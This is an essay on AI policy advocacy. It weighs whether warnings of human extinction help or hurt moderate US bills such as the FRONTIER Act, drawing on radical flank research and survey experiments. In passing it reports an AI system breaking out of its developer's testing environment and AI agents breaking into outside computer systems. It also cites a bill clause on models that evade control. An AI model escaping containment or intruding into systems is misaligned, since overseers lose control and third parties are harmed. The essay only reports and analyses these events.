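# Do Warnings of Human Extinction Help or Hurt Moderate AI Safety Policy?

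## The question and the terms it needs

Campaigners for government oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how to argue for it. Some warn that advanced AI could kill everyone. Others argue from dangers that are closer or easier to picture, such as engineered diseases, cyberattacks, fraud and lost jobs. Many of this second group fear that talk of extinction discredits modest rules on testing and transparency. Their critics reply that lawmakers who never hear the worst case have little reason to act quickly. Much of the dispute is about persuasion, so people who agree on the risk can still disagree about whether to mention it to lawmakers.

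Sociologists have terms for similar quarrels in older movements. A *radical flank* is the part of a movement whose tactics, demands or beliefs go further than those of its main body. A *radical flank effect* is the flank's effect on the moderates, positive if it helps them and negative if it hurts them. In his encyclopedia entry *Radical Flank Effects*, the sociologist Herbert Haines, who was the first to study the subject systematically, counts changes in the moderates' reputations as well as in their effectiveness.

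### One bill and three arguments for it

In July 2026 six members of the US House of Representatives, three from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill to oversee the most advanced AI models. Its duties increase with the size of the company, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Any developer of a "frontier model", a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, would have to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and tell a new official in the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents. Developers with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. Those with revenues above $5 billion and more than $10 billion in spending would have to retain a licensed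 outside body to assess their safeguards continuously. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. The July version also included *preemption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, so states could no longer add their own audit, transparency and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risk.

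An advocate could ask a member of Congress to vote for this bill in at least three ways. The wording here is illustrative:

- Companies are building systems that they may be unable to control, and a system that escaped control could end the human race. Outsiders need to check these systems before that happens.
- A model that goes on sale next year could guide someone with modest training through making a biological weapon. Outsiders need to check for that before the release.
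- AI is already costing people their jobs, helping fraudsters and harming children, while the companies behind it disclose very little. They should have to open their books.

The request is the same each time, but the frame differs. A *frame* is a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations more prominent than others. The *extinction frame* presents AI as a threat to human survival, usually through loss of control over advanced systems. The *catastrophic misuse frame* presents AI as a tool people could use to cause mass harm, for example with bioweapons or cyberattacks. The *everyday harm frame* focuses on harms from AI that people already experience or expect soon, such as job loss, bias, fraud or harm to children.

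The sponsors kept to the middle of this range. In their announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), they spoke of catastrophic risk, clear rules and American leadership. Erin Houchin, a Republican from Indiana, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. None of the six sponsors mentioned extinction, jobs, bias or children.

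The bill's wording leaves room for more than one frame all the same. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that does one of the following:

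- gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, had a person done it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill covers AI that evades control, which is the mechanism behind most extinction scenarios, but its threshold is fifty casualties rather than the eight billion of the extinction frame. An advocate who warns of extinction and one who warns of bioweapons can both point to a clause that addresses their concern. The everyday harm argument fits the bill worst, because the bill's main duties concern catastrophic risk. A worker who backed it out of fear for her job would get little from it. A frame can build support for regulating AI in general and still do little to help pass the particular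 bill a committee is considering.

### Why bioweapons sit between the other two

Commentators often divide worries about AI into short-term and long-term ones, and the people who hold them into two corresponding camps. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe an AI ethics community, which concentrates on issues such as bias, transparency and power, and an extreme-risk community, which concentrates on catastrophe. Drawing on earlier work by Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, they suggest that the short-term and long-term labels combine several separate disagreements: whether to focus on present or future effects, how much uncertainty to tolerate, and whether to prioritize extreme harms or harms of every size.

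A risk's closeness in time, its scale and its resemblance to familiar threats need to be considered separately. A bioweapon made with a chatbot's help is close in time, since it requires only a malicious person and a model somewhat better than those now on sale. Its scale is extreme, with a possible death toll in the millions. It also has a human villain, so it resembles the terrorism and weapons proliferation that governments already have agencies to deal with. Extinction through loss of control is also extreme in scale, but it is not close in time, has no human villain and does not resemble those familiar threats.

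If a bioweapon argument persuades more people than an extinction argument, the reason could be that the threat seems nearer, involves a more familiar kind of culprit, or is more plausible. A study that compares only the two messages cannot separate these explanations. Campos and Schiff also list both biological weapons and rogue AI systems as possible sources of catastrophic or extinction-level risk, so a survey question about "extreme risk" may measure reactions to either.

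### Moderate proposals, pauses and bans

A *moderate proposal* is a measure that lets AI development continue under oversight. One example is the FRONTIER Act. Another is a bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require companies to build in a way to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies under that bill, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Some moderate proposals are already law. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

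A pause or a ban goes further by stopping some kind of development altogether. The usual target is *superintelligence*, a hypothetical AI system that would far exceed human ability at practically every intellectual task. Lawmakers need a sharper definition, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar offered one in a September 2026 bill. It covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The bill would permanently prohibit such systems and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

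Cases between these examples are harder to classify. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three bills that were before Congress in early December. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before any advanced model's release. The draft SAFE AI Act would let a federal testing body limit how fast a company's models may grow in capability, and so in effect forbid fully automated AI research. All three count as moderate proposals because development would continue. But an official who fully used the SAFE AI Act's powers could slow the industry about as much as some advocates of a pause want.

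What counts as moderate also changes over time. Haines notes that researchers generally define radicalism by how legitimate a group's aims, rhetoric and tactics seem to the relevant outside audiences, and audiences change their minds. When the FRONTIER Act appeared, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said in *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, that such a serious bipartisan bill would have been a "pipe dream" not long before. A radical flank can help moderates by causing such a shift, and a study that treats the meaning of "moderate" as fixed will miss it.

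### Radical in tactics, in demands or in beliefs

In *The Radical Flank*, the psychologists Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) describe three ways a group can be more radical than the moderates in its movement. It can use more radical tactics, make more radical political demands, or hold more radical beliefs. The third category also includes word choice and openness to compromise. In AI politics, sabotaging a data centre would be a radical tactic, banning superintelligence is a radical demand, and the claim that AI may well kill everyone is a radical belief.

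People combine beliefs, demands and tactics freely. In 2023 the heads of nearly all the leading AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, signed a public statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that named extinction as a risk of AI. In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This combines a radical belief with a moderate demand and conventional tactics (a signature, a meeting with lawmakers). Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer whom Cappelletti quotes, considers existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course and supports the Sanders–Casar ban, but he too only signed a statement. A trade union could demand a halt to AI over jobs without believing anything unusual about extinction.

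Most people associate the phrase "radical flank" with tactics, and much of the research is about tactics. Dasch and colleagues, for instance, compared violent with nonviolent protesters in both of their experiments, and describe the flank as radical in its methods rather than its demands. People may react differently to a computer scientist who warns of extinction than to a protester who injures a security guard. Findings about violence or disruption therefore apply to extinction warnings only by an analogy that may not hold.

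A radical flank effect also needs two parties, the radicals and the moderates beside them. An advocate who warns of extinction and then asks for incident reports is a single party who has chosen a frame, so the relevant research on whether to drop the warning is about framing. Research on radical flanks addresses whether other people's warnings help or harm an advocate who never mentions extinction, and the answer to that question may be different.

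### Four things a warning could change

"Help" and "hurt" can refer to at least four outcomes:

- *Public support* is how many people favour a measure, or would act for it.
- *Salience* is how much attention an issue gets from the public or from lawmakers, whatever they think should be done.
- *Lawmakers' support* shows in sponsorships, public commitments and votes.
- *Enactment* is the passage of a law or the signing of a binding order.

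Salience can rise while enactment stays flat, as happened in mid-September 2026 after employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly of existential risk. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the warnings had revived interest in several existing bills, but House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that his chamber would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess. A warning might also move two outcomes in opposite directions, by putting AI on a committee's agenda while making a cautious member unwilling to put her name to a bill that the press associates with doomsday.

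Even public support can mean different things. Dasch and colleagues measured whether people intended to join a group's protests, give it money or share its posts. Someone can decline to do any of these and still tell a pollster that AI companies should submit to audits. Dasch and colleagues attribute part of the apparent disagreement in the radical flank literature to researchers often measuring different outcomes. Some possible effects don't involve the public. Campos and Schiff describe radicals who make an opponent more willing to negotiate with moderates. For example, a company might accept audits to prevent a ban, an effect that an opinion poll wouldn't measure.

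### What each kind of study can show

In a *survey experiment*, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce comes from the texts. Good designs change one thing at a time. Dasch and colleagues wrote fictitious newspaper articles about two protest groups and described the moderate group in the same words whether the other group was peaceful or violent, so only the other group could explain a change in how readers saw the moderates. The method's weakness is that participants usually read one text once, without an opposing reply, and report only what they think or intend. It can measure public support, and sometimes the attitudes of lawmakers who agree to take part, but not whether a policy is enacted.

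A *field experiment* also uses random assignment, but in an everyday setting. An organisation might write to every member of Congress, randomly choosing which offices receive a letter about extinction and which receive one about bioweapons, and count the replies. This measures the behaviour of people who do not know they are in a study. But the behaviour is usually minor, such as a reply or a meeting rather than a vote, and there are few legislators to study. If 535 members were split evenly between the two letters and about a fifth replied, a gap of six percentage points between the reply rates could still plausibly be due to chance.

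An *observational study* examines what happened without any intervention by the researcher. Only this design can show how extinction warnings relate to the enactment of policy, since nobody can assign warnings to some congresses and withhold them from others. But it leaves the causes uncertain. For example, Dasch and colleagues cite a finding that the Green Party won fewer votes where environmental sabotage had occurred nearby. The sabotage may have put voters off, or saboteurs may have chosen places that were already turning against the Greens. Researchers can adjust for the differences they know of, but others may still distort the result.

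The difficulty is worse with AI because there are few cases and many things happened at once. The warnings of September 2026 came after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. Solender credits the warnings with reviving bills, but Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal cited the break-ins in their letter pressing for a vote on their bill, a plan for federal evaluation of AI systems. Dates can at least rule out some explanations. OpenAI endorsed independent audits eight days before Sanders and Casar unveiled their proposed ban, so the unveiling cannot have caused the endorsement, although earlier calls for a ban may have contributed.

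## How extreme warnings could help or hurt

Advocates who argue over extinction warnings usually have in mind a mechanism by which a warning affects a vote. Several mechanisms can operate at once. In *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, Chenoweth and Schock (2015) collected from earlier research the ways an armed group might help or harm a nonviolent campaign, and noted that the benefits and harms can cancel out. For example, an armed group might protect protesters from the police but also reduce the number of people willing to protest. A researcher who looked only at whether the campaign succeeded could then find no effect, even if the benefit and the harm were both large. Armed protection has no counterpart in the AI debate, but most of the other mechanisms do.

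### Contrast and its reverse

Someone with no firm view on AI audits may judge them against the alternatives she knows of. If she has heard only of audits and of leaving companies alone, audits are the extreme option. Once a senator proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence, audits become the middle option, and she may accept them without having learned anything new about them. This is the *contrast effect*, in which a moderate position looks more reasonable next to a more extreme one. If this effect occurs, support for audits should rise even among people who reject the ban and disbelieve the warning behind it. Experimenters can test this by showing some people both proposals and others only the audit proposal.

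An extreme demand makes a moderate policy look reasonable by contrast more readily than an extreme belief does. A proposed ban makes an audit look mild, but the claim that everyone may die can instead make the audit look absurdly inadequate.

Simon Lermen worries about the reverse effect, in which moderate proposals make stronger ones look radical. In *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect*, he imagines treasure hunters in a cave where stones have begun to fall. Some want to go deeper and some want to turn back. Then a third group proposes helmets and a slower pace, which makes turning back the radical option. When a large rock falls, the party might have decided to leave, but instead the moderates finally persuade the reckless to put on helmets. The equivalent in AI politics would be a serious accident that led to a reporting rule, after which the alarm that might have produced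 a halt was gone.

The parable is persuasive because helmets cannot hold up a roof and the way out is open. AI policy may differ on both points. A reporting rule can uncover the evidence that convinces people to stop, and where no majority supports stopping, rejecting the rule leaves everyone with no protection. But Lermen identifies a drawback that moderates tend to overlook. If he is right, a warning that helps pass an audit bill has not necessarily made anyone safer.

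### A threat that makes moderates the easier partner

A radical flank can also help moderates without changing anyone's opinion of them, by threatening something their opponents want to avoid. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) models this for campaigns against companies. A confrontational activist threatens to damage two firms. A cooperative activist can work with only one of them, and its endorsement protects that firm from attack. The firms therefore compete for the endorsement by offering concessions, and they value it more when the threatened attack is worse.

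The researchers then had people play the game online, with internet privacy as the issue and a hacking campaign as the threat. The more harm the confrontational activist could do, the more the firms offered to the cooperative one. The players' opinions of each other made little difference to the bidding, so the firms seem to have responded to the threat rather than to any contrast between the two activists. Participants also moved money from the cooperative activist to the confrontational one, which made sense because a stronger threat let the cooperative activist get more from the firms.

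AI companies are in a somewhat different position from these firms. A warning of extinction threatens them only indirectly, by making a ban or a strict licensing law more likely. Accepting audits also doesn't reliably protect a company, because people who want a ban will still want one. If the mechanism holds, companies should concede more to moderates as a ban looks more likely, and lose interest in conceding if that prospect fades.

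### Gupta's account of when moderates gain

In 2002 the political scientist Devashree Gupta set out a game-theoretic account that covers governments as well as companies. In Gupta's account, the moderates, the radicals and the authority they are pressing each weigh the benefits and drawbacks of their moves, given what the others do. In *Harmony in Discord*, a thesis on the US civil rights movement, Rooney (2024) summarises the account as five conditions.

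A flank effect can occur only if the movement contains groups that differ in aims or tactics and the authority recognises the difference. An authority that sees a single movement cannot reward one part of it and not another.

Whether the moderates then gain or lose depends partly on how clearly they set themselves apart, by condemning the radicals or working through established channels. Doing so can lose them support inside the movement, so some hesitate, and their opponents can then blame them for what the radicals do. It also depends on how vulnerable the authority is. Governments prefer to concede nothing, and one that feels able to suppress or outlast the pressure will do so. One that feels cornered will look for a partner and choose the moderates. Finally, a concession costs the authority money, requires it to change policy, and angers its own supporters.

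A small calculation shows how these conditions interact. (The letters and numbers are illustrative, not Gupta's.) Let *c* be the direct cost of granting the moderates' request, *s* the support the government would lose among its own followers by granting it, and *h* the cost of holding out. The government concedes when

*c* + *s* < *h*.

Suppose *c* is 3, *s* is 2 and *h* is 4. The government refuses, because conceding would harm it more (*c* + *s* = 5) than holding out (*h* = 4). If radicals raise *h* to 7, it concedes. But if the same radicals also make the moderates look dangerous, so that *s* rises to 5, the harm from conceding is 8 and the government refuses again. A radical flank helps moderates when it increases the harm to the government from refusing them by more than it increases the political harm from siding with them.

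The inequality also implies that a flank can help only with requests the government was already close to granting. The government would have granted the least demanding requests anyway, and it would refuse the most demanding ones even with a flank. For AI, a request that a flank could help might be independent audits, in a year when a legislature has already accepted incident reports.

Researchers disagree about how strong the flank should be. In the model of Baron and colleagues, a stronger threat is always better for the cooperative activist. But the conference abstract *Strength in Weakness* argues that in political movements, weak flanks are more likely to produce a helpful contrast and good-cop, bad-cop bargaining, while strong ones damage the movement's credibility and muddle its message. Both could be right, because a firm in a private negotiation cares mostly about the harm it might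 suffer, while a government also has to answer to voters. A strong flank gives those voters more reason to fear everyone in the movement.

### Attention, and what it displaces

Legislators can't attend to every issue, and even a popular bill fails if nobody schedules it. A warning of human extinction makes news, so reporters ask legislators about it, legislators ask their staff, and the staff look for existing bills. Moderate bills benefit because they are ready. If warnings work this way, existing proposals should get more hearings and sponsors, while opinions of their merits stay the same.

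Gabriel Alfour devised a plan for the campaign group ControlAI to brief institutions on extinction risk. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), he argues that the real obstacle is that most policymakers have never heard of the risk. In his view, think tanks worry so much about looking respectable because they behave as though policymakers had already heard the argument and needed persuading. If he is right, the choice of message matters less than how many policymakers' offices receive one.

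AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that campaigns for accountability in automated systems, replies that attention to extinction comes at the expense of other subjects. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp say that their organisation takes long-term risks seriously. They object to a style of reasoning in which even a 1% chance of catastrophe, multiplied by a practically infinite number of future people, outweighs any present harm. They add that the 1% comes from experts' personal judgements about something unprecedented, not from an observed frequency such as how often a coin lands heads.

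They also think this focus suits the companies, because profits continue if AI remains controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. A firm can therefore fund research on superintelligence while avoiding responsibility for what its products do today. They would rather see work such as assessing AI's effects on fundamental rights and investigating data centres and the conditions of workers who train AI.

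Their objection is strongest against an advocate who concedes that extinction is very unlikely but argues that the number of possible future people makes even a small risk important. It is weaker against one who thinks AI will probably kill people alive today, because that argument doesn't depend on counting future generations. The point about business models also depends on what the advocate asks for. Voluntary safety research costs a company little, but the ban Sanders and Casar proposed would stop the work its investors are paying for.

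### Candour and credibility

Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with the institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. He wants people who fear extinction to say so, especially if they work in policy. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argues that listeners pick up social cues, so a speaker who seems embarrassed by a belief leads the audience to see it as embarrassing. He also argues that mild requests make the warnings harder to believe, because people who really thought everyone was going to die would ask for more than annual reports. A politician who notices the mismatch will suspect another motive, such as protecting large companies from smaller rivals. Soares thinks some politicians saw SB 1047, the Californian safety bill that the governor vetoed in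 2024, in this way.

He is asking advocates to say plainly what they believe, which doesn't require a harsh tone. They can tell a senator their view, acknowledge that the senator may disagree, and offer to work together where their interests overlap. He doesn't object to talk of bioweapons in itself, but he does object when someone whose real fear is superintelligence talks about terrorists because it feels safer.

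As evidence, Soares describes a dinner where other guests said only that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The elected official present replied that a far bigger worry was superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares also says that when he and Yudkowsky asked seven national security professionals to endorse their book, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That is a striking response from a group with no obvious reason to be sympathetic, but seven people is a small number, and praising a book is not the same as backing a bill. Most of the politicians they approached declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would endorse it in public. These anecdotes are some evidence that blunt warnings can be well received in private, but very little evidence that they win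 public commitments.

The best reply to Soares came from a commenter on his post, who agreed that advocates should state their concerns plainly but thought they shouldn't treat them as obvious. A listener who finds a claim far from obvious may wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks she is a fool. The commenter advised saying which parts are easier to accept, such as that AI is a very big deal, and which are harder. Soares agreed that a speaker should take account of what the listener already believes. Another commenter wrote that the position an advocate states with confidence need not be that everyone dies. Candour is a reason to warn of extinction only for advocates who believe the warning, and one who worries more about engineered viruses should, by the same reasoning, talk about viruses.

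A speaker can lose credibility even when his warning is sincere. Listeners who find it implausible may conclude that he has poor judgement and discount the rest of what he says, including sensible proposals on audits. If so, the warning should turn sceptics against his moderate proposals as well. Some sceptics also take the warning for a familiar trick. A commenter on Soares's post observed that people often hear that a tiny chance of something enormous deserves their attention, and have learned to ignore that argument. Soares blames timid advocates, who talk of tiny chances when they think the danger is substantial.

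In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how AI companies could reduce risk, gives a reason why radicals might deserve less credence. He uses "radicals" for people who campaign for costly restrictions and "moderates" for people who look for cheap measures that companies might adopt. Shlegeris says he spends his time trying to persuade company staff who know the subject well. They notice if he bluffs, they can attack a weak step in an argument, and he can see whether they do what he asked. A campaigner who addresses the public has to win attention first and suffers less for being wrong. Shlegeris thinks many radical advocates have become sloppy as a result. He doesn't conclude that moderates have the better strategy, and he grants that working at an AI company carries substantial risks to a person's judgement.

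Yudkowsky answered him in the comments. He recalled a report that in 2021 put the median date for human-level AI around 2050, and another that estimated the risk of catastrophe at 5%. Both came from people around Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. He thought both reports sounded moderate but were badly wrong, and he argued that people who want to sound reasonable end up believing whatever sounds reasonable. Other commenters corrected his description of the second report, and he accepted the correction.

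Another commenter noticed that Shlegeris was defending moderate strategies, while Yudkowsky was attacking moderate beliefs. Shlegeris himself favors a moderate strategy but holds a belief that few people would call moderate, describing AI companies as "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world". A lawmaker deciding whom to trust would do better to look at a witness's past predictions than at how moderate the witness sounds.

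### Association and the case against a movement

The *association effect* is the opposite of contrast: a moderate position loses support because the audience lumps it together with an extreme one. Grandy and Hiatt write that people who use moderate tactics come to seem as extreme as the more visible radicals. Few voters can tell an organisation that drafts audit rules from one that blockades an office, so they think of both as "AI safety", and the blockade is what they have seen on the news. Opponents of regulation have good reason to encourage the confusion. If this effect occurs, moderates will lose support without changing what they say, and they will lose most where they share a name, staff or funders with the radicals.

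In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published shortly before Soares and Yudkowsky's book, Anton Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates when the public sees the two as clearly separate. He thinks that separation is unlikely if the same donors pay for the protests and the policy experts, and this is central to his argument against building a popular movement. He notes that the field had already suffered from its links to the disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, and that protests get more coverage than Bankman-Fried did.

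Leicht also worries that the field could lose support it already has. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, and he thinks public opposition mattered to them because it looked spontaneous. A politician listens to 5,000 campaigners because they suggest that many more people feel the same way, not because of their own votes. If she learns that a funder recruited them, they are no longer good evidence of wider opinion.

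A movement would also find it hard to change its demands. Leicht observes that a campaign to pause AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would already have become unworkable. Road safety campaigners can move from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone can see whether deaths are falling. Extinction risk has no such visible measure, so many supporters would see a new demand as a betrayal, and more popular causes could take over the movement. Leicht prefers small groups that each speak for a particular constituency, such as artists concerned about copyright or young people concerned about sexual abuse images.

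Most of this is an argument against organising the public around AI safety, however the organisers frame it. It does not help an expert decide what to say in a private meeting with a senator.

*The AI safety movement needs normies*, which appeared in the online AI publication Transformer in spring 2026, makes the opposing case, starting from the movement's weak position. In a poll the year before, existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group, and a political fund backed by AI investors and executives had reported raising more than $75 million. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, argues in the article that Congress will legislate on AI in any case and that organised constituencies will shape what it passes. On this view, people who fear for their jobs or their children are ready to organise now, and campaigners can raise extinction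 later, as the extreme form of something these people already fear: a few unaccountable companies gaining power over everyone else.

Transformer and Leicht agree that warnings of extinction do not mobilise large numbers of people, but disagree about whether to build a mass movement around other issues. Leicht's strongest reply is that a coalition of people with different grievances would put those grievances first, and that halting new data centres is no substitute for testing dangerous models. McCoy would answer that experts without voters behind them may get neither. Such a coalition might also struggle to hold together. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* found little cohesion between Hollywood writers striking over AI clauses, towns protesting against data centres and researchers writing about the singularity.

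Later events illustrate both association and distancing. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old who, according to Transformer, had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat forum of PauseAI, a protest group. PauseAI had not encouraged the attack but had to condemn it. Earlier, the Center for AI Safety had parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he spoke of burning down AI laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language. In Gupta's terms, the Center was sending a costly signal of difference, because it gave up a communicator with decades of experience in television and video so that outsiders would not take his words as its position.

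### Partisanship and fatalism

A warning can also divide people by party. If a well-known politician takes it up, voters on the other side may associate it with their opponents and then judge it more by party than by the argument. The gap between the parties can widen even if average support barely moves, which makes it harder to pass a bill that needs votes from both sides. *The current AI strategic landscape*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do good by careful calculation), compares the situation to climate politics and expresses concern that a left–right split over AI is almost inevitable.

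Whether a warning polarises depends more on who delivers it than on its content. Everyday harms can split the parties too, and Leicht expects job losses to do so. Worries about AI have so far come from both sides. Leicht credits the nationalist commentator Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn with voicing public opposition to the moratorium, while Soares and Yudkowsky met Bernie Sanders in February 2026. An advocate worried about polarisation might therefore gain more by recruiting another messenger than by softening the warning.

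Fatalism differs from the other harms because it affects people who believe the warning. They accept that AI may kill everyone, decide that nothing they do could matter, and disengage. If this happened, concern would rise while letters to Congress stayed flat or fell. Asking for a modest policy may make fatalism worse, because an incident-reporting rule seems a weak response to the threat of extinction. Sherman told Transformer that the job was to convince people "that they can make a difference", not that superintelligence is bad.

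Müller and Spielkamp see a similar danger in treating superintelligence as inevitable, whether with hope or dread, because citizens then discuss how to adapt to the technology instead of whether they want it. Soares and Yudkowsky's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does leave room for choice. But a listener who misses the "if", or assumes that someone will build it anyway, will hear a prediction that everyone will die.

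### Why average support does not settle the question

A warning can clearly raise support for a bill and still defeat it. In a hypothetical chamber of 100 members, an audit bill needs 60 votes to pass, just as most bills in the US Senate need 60 to end debate. Each member's support is a number from 0 to 100, and members at 50 or above vote for the bill. A group of scientists then warns that AI could cause human extinction.

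| | Members | Support before the warning | Support after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm supporters | 50 | 70 | 80 |
| Waverers | 12 | 55 | 45 |
| Opponents | 38 | 20 | 25 |
| **Average support** | | **49.2** | **54.9** |
| **Votes for the bill** | | **62** | **50** |

The warning raises average support by almost six points by making supporters keener and opponents slightly less hostile, but neither change affects any votes. The 12 waverers come from districts where voters mock talk of doomsday, so their support drops below 50, and the bill falls ten votes short instead of passing with two to spare.

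The reverse can happen just as easily. Suppose the warning raises waverers' support from 45 to 55, lowers opponents' from 20 to 10, and leaves supporters' at 70. Average support drops from 48 to 45.4, but the bill goes from 50 votes to 62 and passes.

A national poll has the same limitation. It can show a gain in support among people whose representatives were already in favour, but miss a smaller loss in the dozen districts that decide the outcome. To predict the vote, a pollster would need to know where the pivotal members stand, what their voters and donors think, and how close each member is to switching sides.

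The example also depends on the bill coming to a vote without the warning. If the chamber's leaders would otherwise have ignored the bill, its 62 supporters would never have had the chance to vote for it, and the sponsors are better off with 50 votes on a scheduled bill. They could then weaken the bill, perhaps by letting companies audit themselves, to try to win back ten of the twelve waverers. If that worked, a study that recorded only whether the bill passed would count the warning as a success and miss the fact that the bill had been weakened.

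## Experiments on radical and moderate groups

Several research teams have tested whether contrast or association has the stronger effect. They described the same moderate group to every participant and varied only the other groups presented alongside it.

### Radical tactics and radical demands

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The first group's description had four versions, which combined moderate or radical demands with moderate or radical tactics. The second group was moderate, and its description was the same for every participant.

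In the first experiment, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group. Depending on the version, the group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to all use of animals for food and other products. Its members either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. In the second, 1,656 people read about a climate group that wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. Its members either held marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at their employees' cars.

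Average support for the unchanging moderate group was as follows:

| The other group's demands and tactics | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demands, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate demands, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical demands, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical demands, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics increased average support for the moderates across both kinds of demand, from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the second. Each gain is about 0.14 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary. If the public were evenly split for and against a group, a shift of that size would win over roughly 6 people in 100. Radical tactics also made participants in the climate experiment more willing to sign the moderates' petition or attend their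 event.

Radical demands made almost no difference to support for the moderates, about 0.02 of a standard deviation in each experiment. Simpson and colleagues conclude that tactics produce the effect. They suspect that the public judges a group more by what it has done than by what it says it wants.

This result matters for AI because most people who warn of extinction use conventional tactics. Their warning is a radical belief, and neither experiment varied how radical a group's beliefs were. But if what a group does matters more than what it says, a radical belief should help the moderates no more than a radical demand did.

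One reason to be careful with that inference is that the radical tactics were more shocking than the radical demands. In the climate experiment, participants' ratings of how radical the first group was rose by 46 points when its tactics changed and by 26 when its demands did. If demands had the same effect as tactics per point of perceived radicalism, they would have raised support for the moderates by a little under a tenth of a standard deviation, which samples of this size can barely rule out.

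The moderate groups were also not asking for a milder version of what the radicals wanted. The one in the climate experiment educated the public and helped communities manage their infrastructure and natural resources, so readers had little basis for comparing its work with a demand to end fossil fuels within a year. An audit bill is much more directly comparable to a ban on superintelligence.

The third row of the table is closest to AI politics because it combines a radical demand with peaceful tactics. In both experiments, support for the moderates was slightly higher in that row than in the first, though chance could easily explain differences this small. Still, neither experiment shows any sign that another group's radical demand reduced support for the moderates.

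In the animal rights experiment, radical demands and radical tactics both reduced support for the first group. Support fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when the group called for an end to all animal products, and from 3.94 to 2.99 when it blocked roads and threw blood. The radical demands reduced support about twice as much as the radical tactics did.

### Why the moderates gained

Simpson and colleagues also asked participants how radical the moderates seemed and how much they identified with them, meaning how much they felt they had in common. The answers fit a chain of three steps. The moderates seemed less radical next to a group that threw stones, participants then identified with them more, and those who identified with them more also supported them more. Identification statistically accounted for the whole gain in support.

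The evidence about identification is weaker than the main result because the researchers assigned the tactics at random but measured identification rather than assigning it. Some people may say they have a lot in common with a group because they already support it.

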